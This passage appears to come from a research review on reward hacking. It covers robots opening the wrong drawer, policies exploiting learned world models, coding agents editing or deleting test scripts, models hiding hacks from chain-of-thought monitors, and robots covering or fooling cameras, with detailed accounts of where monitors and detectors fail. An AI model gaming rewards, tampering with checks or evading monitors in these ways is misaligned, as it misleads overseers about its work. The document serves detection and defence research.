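The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the study, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so people could label the videos by hand where no simulator is available. It was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, though they made two of the predictions only after training. They also applied it to videos of the physical arm before training. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, successes 0.34 and all attempts 0.10, so the check would have given a warning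 there too.

The check can only detect failures that a developer has thought to label. The developer also has to work out which outcomes a failure replaces, because its score should be compared with theirs. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the overall average. On the stacking task, it mostly replaced correct stacks, so the right comparison was with the score for success.

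When the check gives a warning, the reward needs to change. Luo and colleagues remove any credit the robot gets for moving objects that the instruction does not name. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final state, returned those objects to their starting positions, rendered the camera frames again and scored them with Robometer. In the new frames, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have achieved nothing, and the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

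Training on this *re-rendered reward* raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same results as training on the ground truth. In the stacking scene where Robometer had caused problems, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 percent.

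Two simpler repairs failed. Cancelling the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved also penalized successful attempts, because the arm often nudged the other drawers on its way. Subtracting Robometer's score for opening the upper drawer from the original score still ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back made no difference, which confirms that the successful repair worked because it reset the objects.

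Another option is to train a small classifier on labelled attempts to recognise success, and multiply its output by Robometer's score. This prevented the increase in wrong-object failures on the drawer task, but the classifier did equally well without Robometer. It also needed 384 labelled attempts, and the main reason to use a general reward model is to avoid such labelling.

The re-rendered reward needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore the objects and redraw the scene. A robot learning in a real kitchen has no saved state to restore, so its developers would need another way to remove the false credit. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. Robometer's examples of wrong instructions came from pairing videos of different tasks, which are often easy to tell apart. However, RoboReward was trained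 on videos paired with slightly wrong instructions, and it still gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95. More such examples may help, but they might have to be very close to the mistakes a policy actually makes.

The study covered only two tasks and tested only the drawer task on hardware. All the reinforcement learning was done in simulation, so the trials show that a habit learned in simulation can carry over to a physical arm, but not that training on the arm would have produced it. Liang and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that it could, because RoboReward reinforced the wrong behaviour while the policy was training on real hardware.

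The starting policies were also weak. Wrong-object failures become more common by replacing other failures, and a reliable policy has few of those, so the effect should fade as the policy improves. With the drawer scores above, wrong-object failures would keep growing under weak optimisation until only about one other failure remained for every fourteen successes. A developer who starts with a highly reliable policy may see much less of this problem, but reinforcement learning is most useful for policies that still fail often.

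### Exploits of learned simulators

Practice on real hardware is slow, so developers often train robot policies in simulation. A conventional simulator calculates motion from hand-written equations. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action, and a policy can practise entirely within those predictions. If the reward also comes from a learned model, both the predicted events and the score may be wrong.

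*WoVR* (2026) uses "hallucination" to mean systematic differences between what a world model predicts and what would really happen. The predicted video can look convincing while showing a physically impossible success, and the policy may earn a reward for it. Small errors also grow over time, because the model bases each new prediction on its own earlier ones. According to *VLAW* (2026), the errors tend to favour the robot partly because most training recordings show successful demonstrations. A model trained on many recordings of hands closing on boxes and lifting them, and few of hands missing, may predict a successful lift whenever a hand closes near a box.

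*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) reports policies exploiting errors in a learned world model. The researchers wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained a world model on 16.5 hours of recordings from the real robot, then trained a policy inside it. In one exploit, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

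To correct the world model, the researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model on the recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 more hours of data, a policy trained entirely inside the corrected model lifted the real box in eight of ten trials. This is a practical way to find the model's errors, since training the policy searches for the ones that earn the most false reward. But needing seven rounds for one box suggests that the method could be laborious for a robot with many tasks.

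*HaWMPO* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage during training by giving less weight to the parts of a predicted attempt that seem badly hallucinated, both in the reward and in the changes to the policy. This depends on recognising the hallucinations, and the most convincing ones are presumably the hardest to recognise.

Exploits that depend on false physics, such as a box teleporting into the robot's hand, stop working on a real robot, so developers can find them in a few trials. The habit of opening the wrong drawer persisted on hardware because it doesn't depend on false physics, and Robometer gave it high scores on real video too.

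A policy can also exploit a reward inside a learned simulator without relying on errors in the simulated physics. Amigo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a football goal. Each frame earned a reward of 1 if it resembled people's demonstrations of the task and 10 if the cube had reached the goal. With short episodes of 64 steps, PPO, a standard training method, produced a policy that repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting the smaller reward each time. Doubling the episode length solved this, and the researchers' own training method learned the task with either length.

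This is much the same mistake as the Lego robot's, 22 years later: the reward pays for progress but charges nothing for undoing it. A common remedy is to pay only for changes in progress. If $\Phi_t$ measures progress at step $t$, and the robot earns $\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ at each step, the total over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

Moving back and forth then earns nothing. In one comparison, Luo and colleagues used a reward of this form, with $\Phi$ based on how far the middle drawer was actually open. It raised success by 13.3 points without increasing wrong-object failures. This approach works only if $\Phi$ is right. A visual reward model that mistakes the upper drawer for the middle one would still reward the robot for opening the upper drawer.

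## How is reward hacking detected, and how well?

Luo and colleagues could count wrong-object failures because a simulator recorded which drawer had moved. Elsewhere, people usually have no such record and must infer reward hacking from whatever they can inspect.

| What the detector inspects | Access it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The results of many runs | Failed attempts, and exploits that earn ordinary scores |
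| Hidden tests and file changes | The finished files, and tests the agent never saw | Shortcuts that happen to pass the hidden tests too |
| Transcripts | Everything the agent wrote and did | Exploits in long runs with many tool calls |
| Chain of thought | The raw reasoning, which some developers withhold | Exploits the model doesn't write about |
| Internal activations | The running model itself | Exploits unlike the examples used to train the detector |
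| Video and other sensors | A view that shows the outcome | Outcomes that depend on contact or are hidden from the camera |

### Scores, hidden tests and changed files

A successful exploit often produces an implausibly good result, so METR picked out unusually high scores on RE-Bench and had people read those runs. This wouldn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass-or-fail and no score can exceed 1, so METR used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to look for cheating in each run, and people read the runs it flagged.

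METR compared the monitor with the score check on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods detected two of the five known hacks. The monitor alone detected another two, and the score check alone detected one.

Ecologists use overlapping counts like these to estimate how many animals neither survey saw. If the two methods were independent, the total would be about $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, which leaves one hack that neither method found. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the methods probably miss some of the same hacks, which would make the true total higher. Both methods also raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for people to read.

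Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked several automatic methods against human review. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left the test cases and the testing script in a folder the agents could edit. They held back up to 30 percent of the tests for each problem, recorded changes to the test files, and had language models judge the finished programs. People then reviewed every submission that at least one method had flagged.

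Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classified seven of these as reward hacks and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so a developer could avoid some false alarms by counting the hidden tests each program fails.

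Hidden tests also missed some shortcuts. Three heuristic programs written by Claude Code passed all the tests because the contest's own tests covered the problem poorly. Other programs stored so few of the expected answers that they failed even the visible tests, so a search that starts from passing programs would miss them.

The file check detected real changes but not their purpose. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script in at least five runs, always after writing a correct program, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. In another run, it edited the script, removing the time limit, although its program was correct and passed the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as reward hacking and the deletions as a lesser kind of misbehaviour.

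The language model judges did best. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with every human verdict, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Most of the judges' mistakes were on nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, where the right label was often debatable. Only 12 of the 308 submissions in this comparison were hacks, too few to rank the best judges. People also read few of the submissions that no method had flagged, so a hack that escaped every method would not appear in the error counts.

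Even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work when hacking is rare. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5, and its judge missed 16.7 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs. At those rates the judge would flag about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs, so someone would have to read about 50 runs, seven in ten of them honest.

### Whole transcripts

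The finished files don't always show how an agent produced them. *RH-Detect* tests whether language models can recognise reward hacking from the whole transcript, including any tool calls. Six models read 5,021 cases from six public datasets. For each case, a model saw the task and the response, without being told their source, and estimated the probability that the response was reward hacking.

Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long runs in which an agent uses tools over many steps. METR (2025) built MALT mainly from runs on HCAST and RE-Bench. TRACE is a set of human-verified coding-agent runs. The table gives results for the five detectors tested on all six datasets. For accuracy, a case counts as flagged when the detector's stated probability is at least 50 percent.

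| Detector | AUROC, all cases pooled | AUROC, average over datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE (%) | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | Honest cases flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 80.2 | 96.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 82.5 | 95.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 81.2 | 91.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 76.2 | 88.3 | 6.2 |
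| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 83.0 | 73.6 | 35.3 |

The best pooled AUROC was 0.962, where 1 is perfect. But the four strongest of these detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the rest of the data, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE contain the kind of transcripts that anyone monitoring a working agent has to read.

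The pooled score hides the drop partly because less than a fifth of the cases come from MALT and TRACE, while nearly three quarters come from two other datasets made up mostly of short answers.

Pooling datasets can also raise a detector's AUROC just because the detector recognises which dataset a case came from. Suppose 90 percent of the cases in one dataset are hacks and 10 percent in another of equal size. A detector scores every case in the first dataset 0.9 and every case in the second 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset, because it gives hacks and honest answers the same score. In the pooled data, a random hack comes from the first dataset and a random honest answer from the second 81 percent of the time, and the detector ranks those pairs correctly. Another 18 percent of pairs are ties, which count half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

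Conversely, a detector that ranks cases well within each dataset but uses a different scale for each will look worse when the datasets are pooled. This may be why GPT-5 Nano's pooled score is lower than its average.

The drop on MALT and TRACE may have causes other than tool use. Those transcripts are also longer, cover different tasks and were labelled differently, and a dataset with more labelling errors would look harder for any detector. *RH-Detect* also left out 153 cases longer than 32,000 tokens, which may well have been even harder. But none of these detectors was a leading model by late 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

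Training a detector only modestly improves its average performance on unfamiliar datasets. *RH-Detect* fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each in turn. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on *School of Reward Hacks* it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A similarly trained detector scored 0.997 when the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so a developer who tested a new detector only on familiar data would greatly overestimate how well it works on other data.

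### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan that is unclear from its actions. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote instructions for a classifier that reads the task, the chain of thought and the output. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 others chosen at random. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged chains of thought contained reasoning about reward hacking. Ten random cases are too few to show how much reward hacking the classifier missed, but the pilot did let outsiders check a model's reasoning without the developer releasing all of it.

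Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already studied this kind of monitoring in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They caught an early version of one of the company's o-series models hacking its coding tasks, and examined how well language models could detect this from its final work and from its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought could reveal explicit plans, such as the one quoted earlier to make a checking function always return true.

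The next step was to penalise a model during training whenever the monitor found a plan to hack in its chain of thought. According to METR's summary of the evidence, models under strong training pressure tended to evade the monitor and did not reliably stop hacking. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack, but if it only stops writing about the hack, it also keeps the reward. After such training, a chain of thought that doesn't mention hacking is weak evidence that the model isn't cheating. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find faults in the scoring code and then fixing them.

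Later work found that reasoning can become uninformative even without a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one on a correct reward and one on a flawed reward. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model had to score two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs and received the flawed reward for passing some of the tests but not all.

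The models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 87 percent of their outputs on average, compared with 5 percent for the others. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers three times as long as the limit allowed.

The monitor never saw the outputs, and a word count would have exposed the long answers. The coding reward was also unusual because it gave no reward for a fully correct program, which an ordinary set of weak tests would accept. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often hacks would escape a monitor that reads everything. It does show that a model's reasoning can stop matching its behaviour when no one has trained it to hide anything.

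Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that requires no prior knowledge of the reward's flaw. They collected outputs that had earned different rewards during training, asked a language model to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added that description to the training prompts. The models then mentioned the flawed reward in their reasoning much more often, and two measures of the monitor's performance rose by 24 and 42 percentage points.

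In evaluations of leading models, AISI found that the models often did not reason about their cheating in the chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, although AISI thinks some had misunderstood the rules. AISI relies on an automated monitor and human review of transcripts, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

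The outlook for this method worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring, since a model that can't choose what its reasoning reveals will find it hard to hide a plan. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control. Better base models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves less to monitor. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

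*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, December 2026) similarly concluded that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Reading internal activity

A small classifier can learn to detect reward hacking from a model's *activations*, the numbers the network produces at each layer as it processes text. This can work even when the model writes nothing about an exploit, because the model still has to compute it. The method requires access to the running model, so in practice only the developer or users of an open-weight model can apply it.

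In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) read the activations of Qwen3-8B as it solved programming problems over up to three rounds of testing. They collected 173,561 runs. GPT-5.4 labelled most of them individually by comparing the original and final files, and a human audit of 305 runs confirmed 97 percent of those labels.

Attempted exploits were labelled as positive whether or not they worked, because a model that deletes one failing test and still fails another has shown the same behaviour as one that succeeds. The detector performed substantially better when trained on all attempts than when trained only on successful ones.

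The best version of the detector, which combined activations with simple features of the finished files, reached an AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds of computation. Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each problem and then averaged the results, so the detector could not raise its score by learning which problems make cheating more likely. A version that used only activations could also raise a warning before the model finished writing.

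However, this task was easier than detecting hacks in ordinary use. The model rarely cheated on its own, so the prompts included an instruction to make the tests pass by any means. When the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98 percent of the runs where it cheated, and a simple file comparison would have flagged nearly all of those runs. The detector transferred to runs without the permissive wording, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00, but it has been tried on only one small model.

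Jiang and colleagues then used the detector as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and the detector stayed accurate as the policy changed. A penalty worked much less well in Ward and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, where the model switched to another hack. The wider range of shortcuts in the training data for Jiang's detector may explain the difference.

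In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They trained their monitor on two versions of each model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and one on *School of Reward Hacks*, then tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets.

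The monitor's F1 score, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for models trained on at least some hacks. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks found, and its maximum is 1. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so a monitor that checked only the opening might miss hacks in some models. Since the monitor learned to recognise which version of a model had written an answer, it may partly be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the hack.

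*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model's internals instead of the policy's. It trains two networks against each other while the reward model stays fixed. A "Hacker" policy learns to write answers that score highly without being caught, while an "Auditor" uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine.

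The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. The researchers therefore compare each one with a pair of answers that people have already ranked, using the score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is how far the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the Hacker's answer scores no higher than the preferred one. $C$ compares two directions in the reward model's internal space, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the directions match. If the rejected answer earns 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's 4, $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is 0.2 and the Hacker's answer seems to be better in the same way as the preferred one. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.6 and the Hacker's answer is likely an exploit.

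After this contest, ordinary RLHF uses the reward $R \times A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severely a low $A$ reduces the reward. With $\gamma = 1$, an answer that scores 4 but has a 10 percent chance of being genuine earns 0.4.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | With the Auditor |
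|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 18.4 |

Helpfulness in the sycophancy test hardly changed, at 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 without. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. But the policy still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before RLHF, so many exploits got past the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during the final training and argue that its contest with the Hacker has prepared it for worse exploits than it will meet there. That holds only if the Hacker found most of the exploits that a longer training run would find. The method also needs a learned reward model, because the Auditor reads the model's activations and a program that runs unit tests has none.

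### What carries over to robots

Many robot policies turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without writing any reasoning that people could read. A log of joint angles is also much harder to interpret than a log of commands. Detecting an exploit therefore requires independent evidence of what happened.

In simulation, the program's record of the objects can be used to check what the robot did. Without that record, the usual checks can mislead, as they would have when Luo and colleagues' arm learned to open the wrong drawer.

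For robots, the choice of sensor matters. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied attempts that a simulated two-armed robot had wrongly recorded as successes. The robot's own check used only data from its joints. Bedi trained one detector on joint velocities and another on simple features of the final camera image, then compared both with the simulator's record.

In the task of passing a cube from one arm to the other, joint data exposed 97 percent of the false successes and the camera 99 percent. In the task of inserting a peg, joint data exposed 65 percent and the camera 94 percent. Bedi regards the joint data figures as upper limits because some of them relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real robot would hide.

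Camera footage helps only if something can interpret it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 vision-language detectors could tell if a recorded attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, most of them real robots. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. RoboReward-8B, the reward model that Luo and colleagues also tested, scored 0.62.

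The detectors did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully seated, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome improved the best detector by just over two points. The bias towards success makes them especially poor at finding reward hacking, because an exploit of a visual reward model by definition looks like success to a similar model.

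A visual detector can also become less sensitive as the robot improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using the simulator's record to decide which attempts to learn from. A vision-language model judged every attempt but did not influence the training. In one common failure, the arm kept holding the cube above the floor of the tray. If $b$ is the share of attempts that fail in this way and $c$ is the share of those failures that the judge accepts as successes, the share of all attempts that fail in this way undetected is $m = b \times c$.

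| | Success (%) | Failures of this kind, $b$ (%) | Accepted by the judge, $c$ (%) | Undetected, $m$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 66.8 | 15.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| During training | 97.0 | 1.8 | 50.0 | 0.9 |

The judge missed fewer failures overall, but it missed a larger share of the failures that remained. More of these now happened with the cube below the rim of the tray, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 attempts in which the arm held the cube below the rim, and none of the 160 in which the arm held it above the rim.

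An earlier check of this judge, with the same task and camera, found no errors because it included no failures below the rim. The robot had no incentive to fool the judge here, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts would, and it would probably move towards the hidden region faster. Guan and colleagues used a simple scripted controller, and only 175 such failures remained during training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other robots. A developer should still test a detector again on failures from the trained policy.

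Monitors can read activations in robots too. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features in a robot policy that correspond to facts such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper will close next". The monitor raises an alarm when these features depart from their pattern in successful attempts. In simulation, it detected failures of a policy called π0.5 with an AUROC of 0.991. On a physical arm, its best version reached 0.84 on one task and 0.70 on another, but there were few attempts and the uncertainty was wide. Operators had also stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds, which left little failure data to learn from.

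This method detects failures of any kind, not reward hacking in particular. The internal features may look much the same whether the arm smoothly opens the wrong drawer or the right one, unless they encode which drawer it is heading for. Someone would also have to label such attempts as failures before the monitor could learn from them.

### The cost of labels

All of these detectors need labelled cases, if only to measure their errors. In language settings, cases take little effort to produce but can take a lot of work to judge, because reviewers may need to know the task well. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts, of which people reviewed 2,690. Jiang and colleagues used very little human time per case because a model judged 136,900 runs and people audited 305. However, a model's labels may miss the same cases as the detectors they are used to train.

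Unlike language model outputs, robot attempts are often easier to judge than to produce. A viewer can see in seconds which drawer an arm has opened, but each real attempt occupies a machine, and someone usually has to reset the scene. Navasardyan and colleagues describe one evaluation of seven robot policies that took 600 attempts across seven institutions. More typically, researchers compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials. An exploit that occurs in 5 percent of attempts has a 28 percent chance of never appearing in 25 trials, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 trials. Simulation can label outcomes with little extra effort, but only those its designers thought to record.

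## Are rewards read from sensors easier to game than rewards computed in software?

A unit test runs the program that it scores. A camera or force sensor gives only partial and noisy evidence about a room, so a reward based on that evidence can be wrong even if the scoring program works perfectly. If two states of the room, $s_1$ and $s_2$, produce the same image, any reward computed from the image must treat them alike:

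$$O(s_1) = O(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R(O(s_1)) = R(O(s_2))$$

$O$ gives the image the camera records in a state, and $R$ is the program that scores it. If a clean floor ($s_1$) and a floor with the dirt hidden ($s_2$) produce the same image, improving $R$ will not help tell them apart.

Software checks have a similar gap. The Fibonacci test described earlier gives the same reward to a working function and to one that has stored three answers, but an engineer can expose the difference by running the function on a fourth number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that engineers can run a scoring program on any input, but finding out what a sensor would record in every state of the world is harder.

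### A cleaning robot and two cameras

Suppose a robot has to clean a floor, and a camera on the ceiling scores the result. The robot earns 1 point for each piece of dirt that disappears from the picture and loses points for the time and energy it uses. It loses 0.8 points for carrying a piece to the bin and 0.2 for pushing it under the sofa. The camera can't show what is under the sofa, so the highest-scoring policy is to push all the dirt there.

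Now suppose the owner adds a second camera near the floor to show the space under the sofa. The best policy depends on how the scoring program combines the two pictures.

| What the robot does with a piece of dirt | Ceiling camera only | Average of both cameras | Point only if neither shows dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries it to the bin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pushes it under the sofa | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

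Averaging lowers the reward for hiding dirt, but that reward is still higher than the reward for cleaning. Under the strict rule in the last column, hiding loses points and the best policy is to clean.

The strict rule works only if hiding dirt where neither camera can see it always takes more than 0.8 points off the robot's reward. If pushing dirt behind a bookcase, out of sight of both cameras, takes off 0.6 points, the robot earns 0.4 points per piece, twice what it earns by cleaning.

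The robot could also cover the cameras. Suppose the program counts a blank picture as a clean floor, and the robot loses 1 point for each camera it covers. It loses 2 points for covering both, however much dirt there is, so with ten pieces on the floor it earns 8 points this way and only 2 by cleaning. If the owner stopped rewarding blank pictures, the robot could still get the reward by putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of each lens.

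Requiring every camera to report a clean floor also withholds reward from robots that earned it. If each camera independently reports dirt on a clean floor 5 percent of the time, a robot that cleans the floor loses about 10 percent of its points with two cameras and 14 percent with three.

### When the reward signal is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general model of such errors. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out when it gets wet, so the robot receives the maximum reward for as long as it stands in the shower.

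In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives only an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the *corruption function* for that state. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. In a state where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged. Random noise would average out over repeated readings, but this kind of error is the same every time. The model also covers software faults, such as the flawed score in the boat race, so it does not by itself show that sensors are worse.

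The main result is an impossibility theorem. It concerns an agent's regret, measured here against an agent that knew exactly which environment it was in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \left(\text{worst-case regret of } \pi'\right)$$

So even the best policy can do no better than halve the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

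The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1 - r$ instead, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. If the robot distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead, it might be in the world where the reward for cakes is corrupt.

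The theorem allows sensors to fail in any way, which is too pessimistic for a real camera. But Everitt and colleagues also proved a negative result under more favorable assumptions. They limited the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and made high rewards common. In some environments, the agent still lost nearly all the reward it could have had. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it could lose up to 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1. Even an agent that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward could lose this much, because it had no way to learn which states were corrupt.

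An ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a robot whose sensor wrongly reports a high reward in the shower gets no evidence that the reading is wrong. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower was useful, it would have independent evidence. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state from a place known to give correct readings, or if at most $q$ states give corrupt readings and it can check each state from more than $2q$ places. In the second case, most of the readings for each state must be right.

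The theorem is about an agent's sources of information, but the same counting applies to cameras. If at most one camera is wrong, the majority of three is right, while two can only reveal a disagreement. That limit is hard to justify because, although faults in separate cameras may be rare and unrelated, the bookcase hides the dirt behind it from all of them. A majority rule is also easier to exploit than the strict rule, since the robot needs to hide dirt from only two of the three cameras.

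Everitt and colleagues also studied *quantilisation*, a remedy that needs no extra sensors. The agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, it loses at most about 0.06 points per step on average. Quantilisation would help much less in a room with many hiding places, where a large share of the high-scoring outcomes would be false.

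### Agents that control what they observe

A robot can control what it observes by covering a camera. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an extreme version of this, in which an agent has a "delusion box" that lets it replace any observation with one it chooses. The paper considers four idealised agents, each far more capable than any real computer program could be.

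The first agent maximises reward. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1 - p)$, because the agent gets $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

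If the agent earns 0.5 without cheating, it needs to be about 67 percent sure that the box exists. At 0.9, it needs to be about 91 percent sure because it has less to gain from cheating.

The second agent pursues a goal defined by its observations, and the third tries to predict its observations correctly. Both also use the box, since it can show the second agent its goal and the third an easily predicted sequence. Only the fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids relying on the box, because invented observations would teach it nothing. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't prove them rigorously. They also assume that the agent can operate the box without effort, whereas a real robot has to find a way to fool its sensors and expend effort doing it.

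*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* later distinguished two problems. In *reward function tampering*, an agent changes the program that computes its reward or the feedback that trains that program, as language agents do when they edit their tests. In *input tampering*, the agent changes the information the program receives. One hypothetical example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

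The paper counts a change to a sensor's view as tampering only if it moves the relationship between the sensor and the task outside the range the designers intended. Hanging a cloth over the camera clearly does this, while pushing dirt under the sofa is a borderline case.

The same paper notes that an agent has less reason to interfere with a sensor that it also needs in order to act. A robot that steers by the scoring camera would blind itself by covering it, but it could cover a separate scoring camera and keep working. This is a problem for designers, because a separate camera is also the natural way to get an independent check. A shared camera also gives only limited protection, because the robot could cover it once it had nothing left to do.

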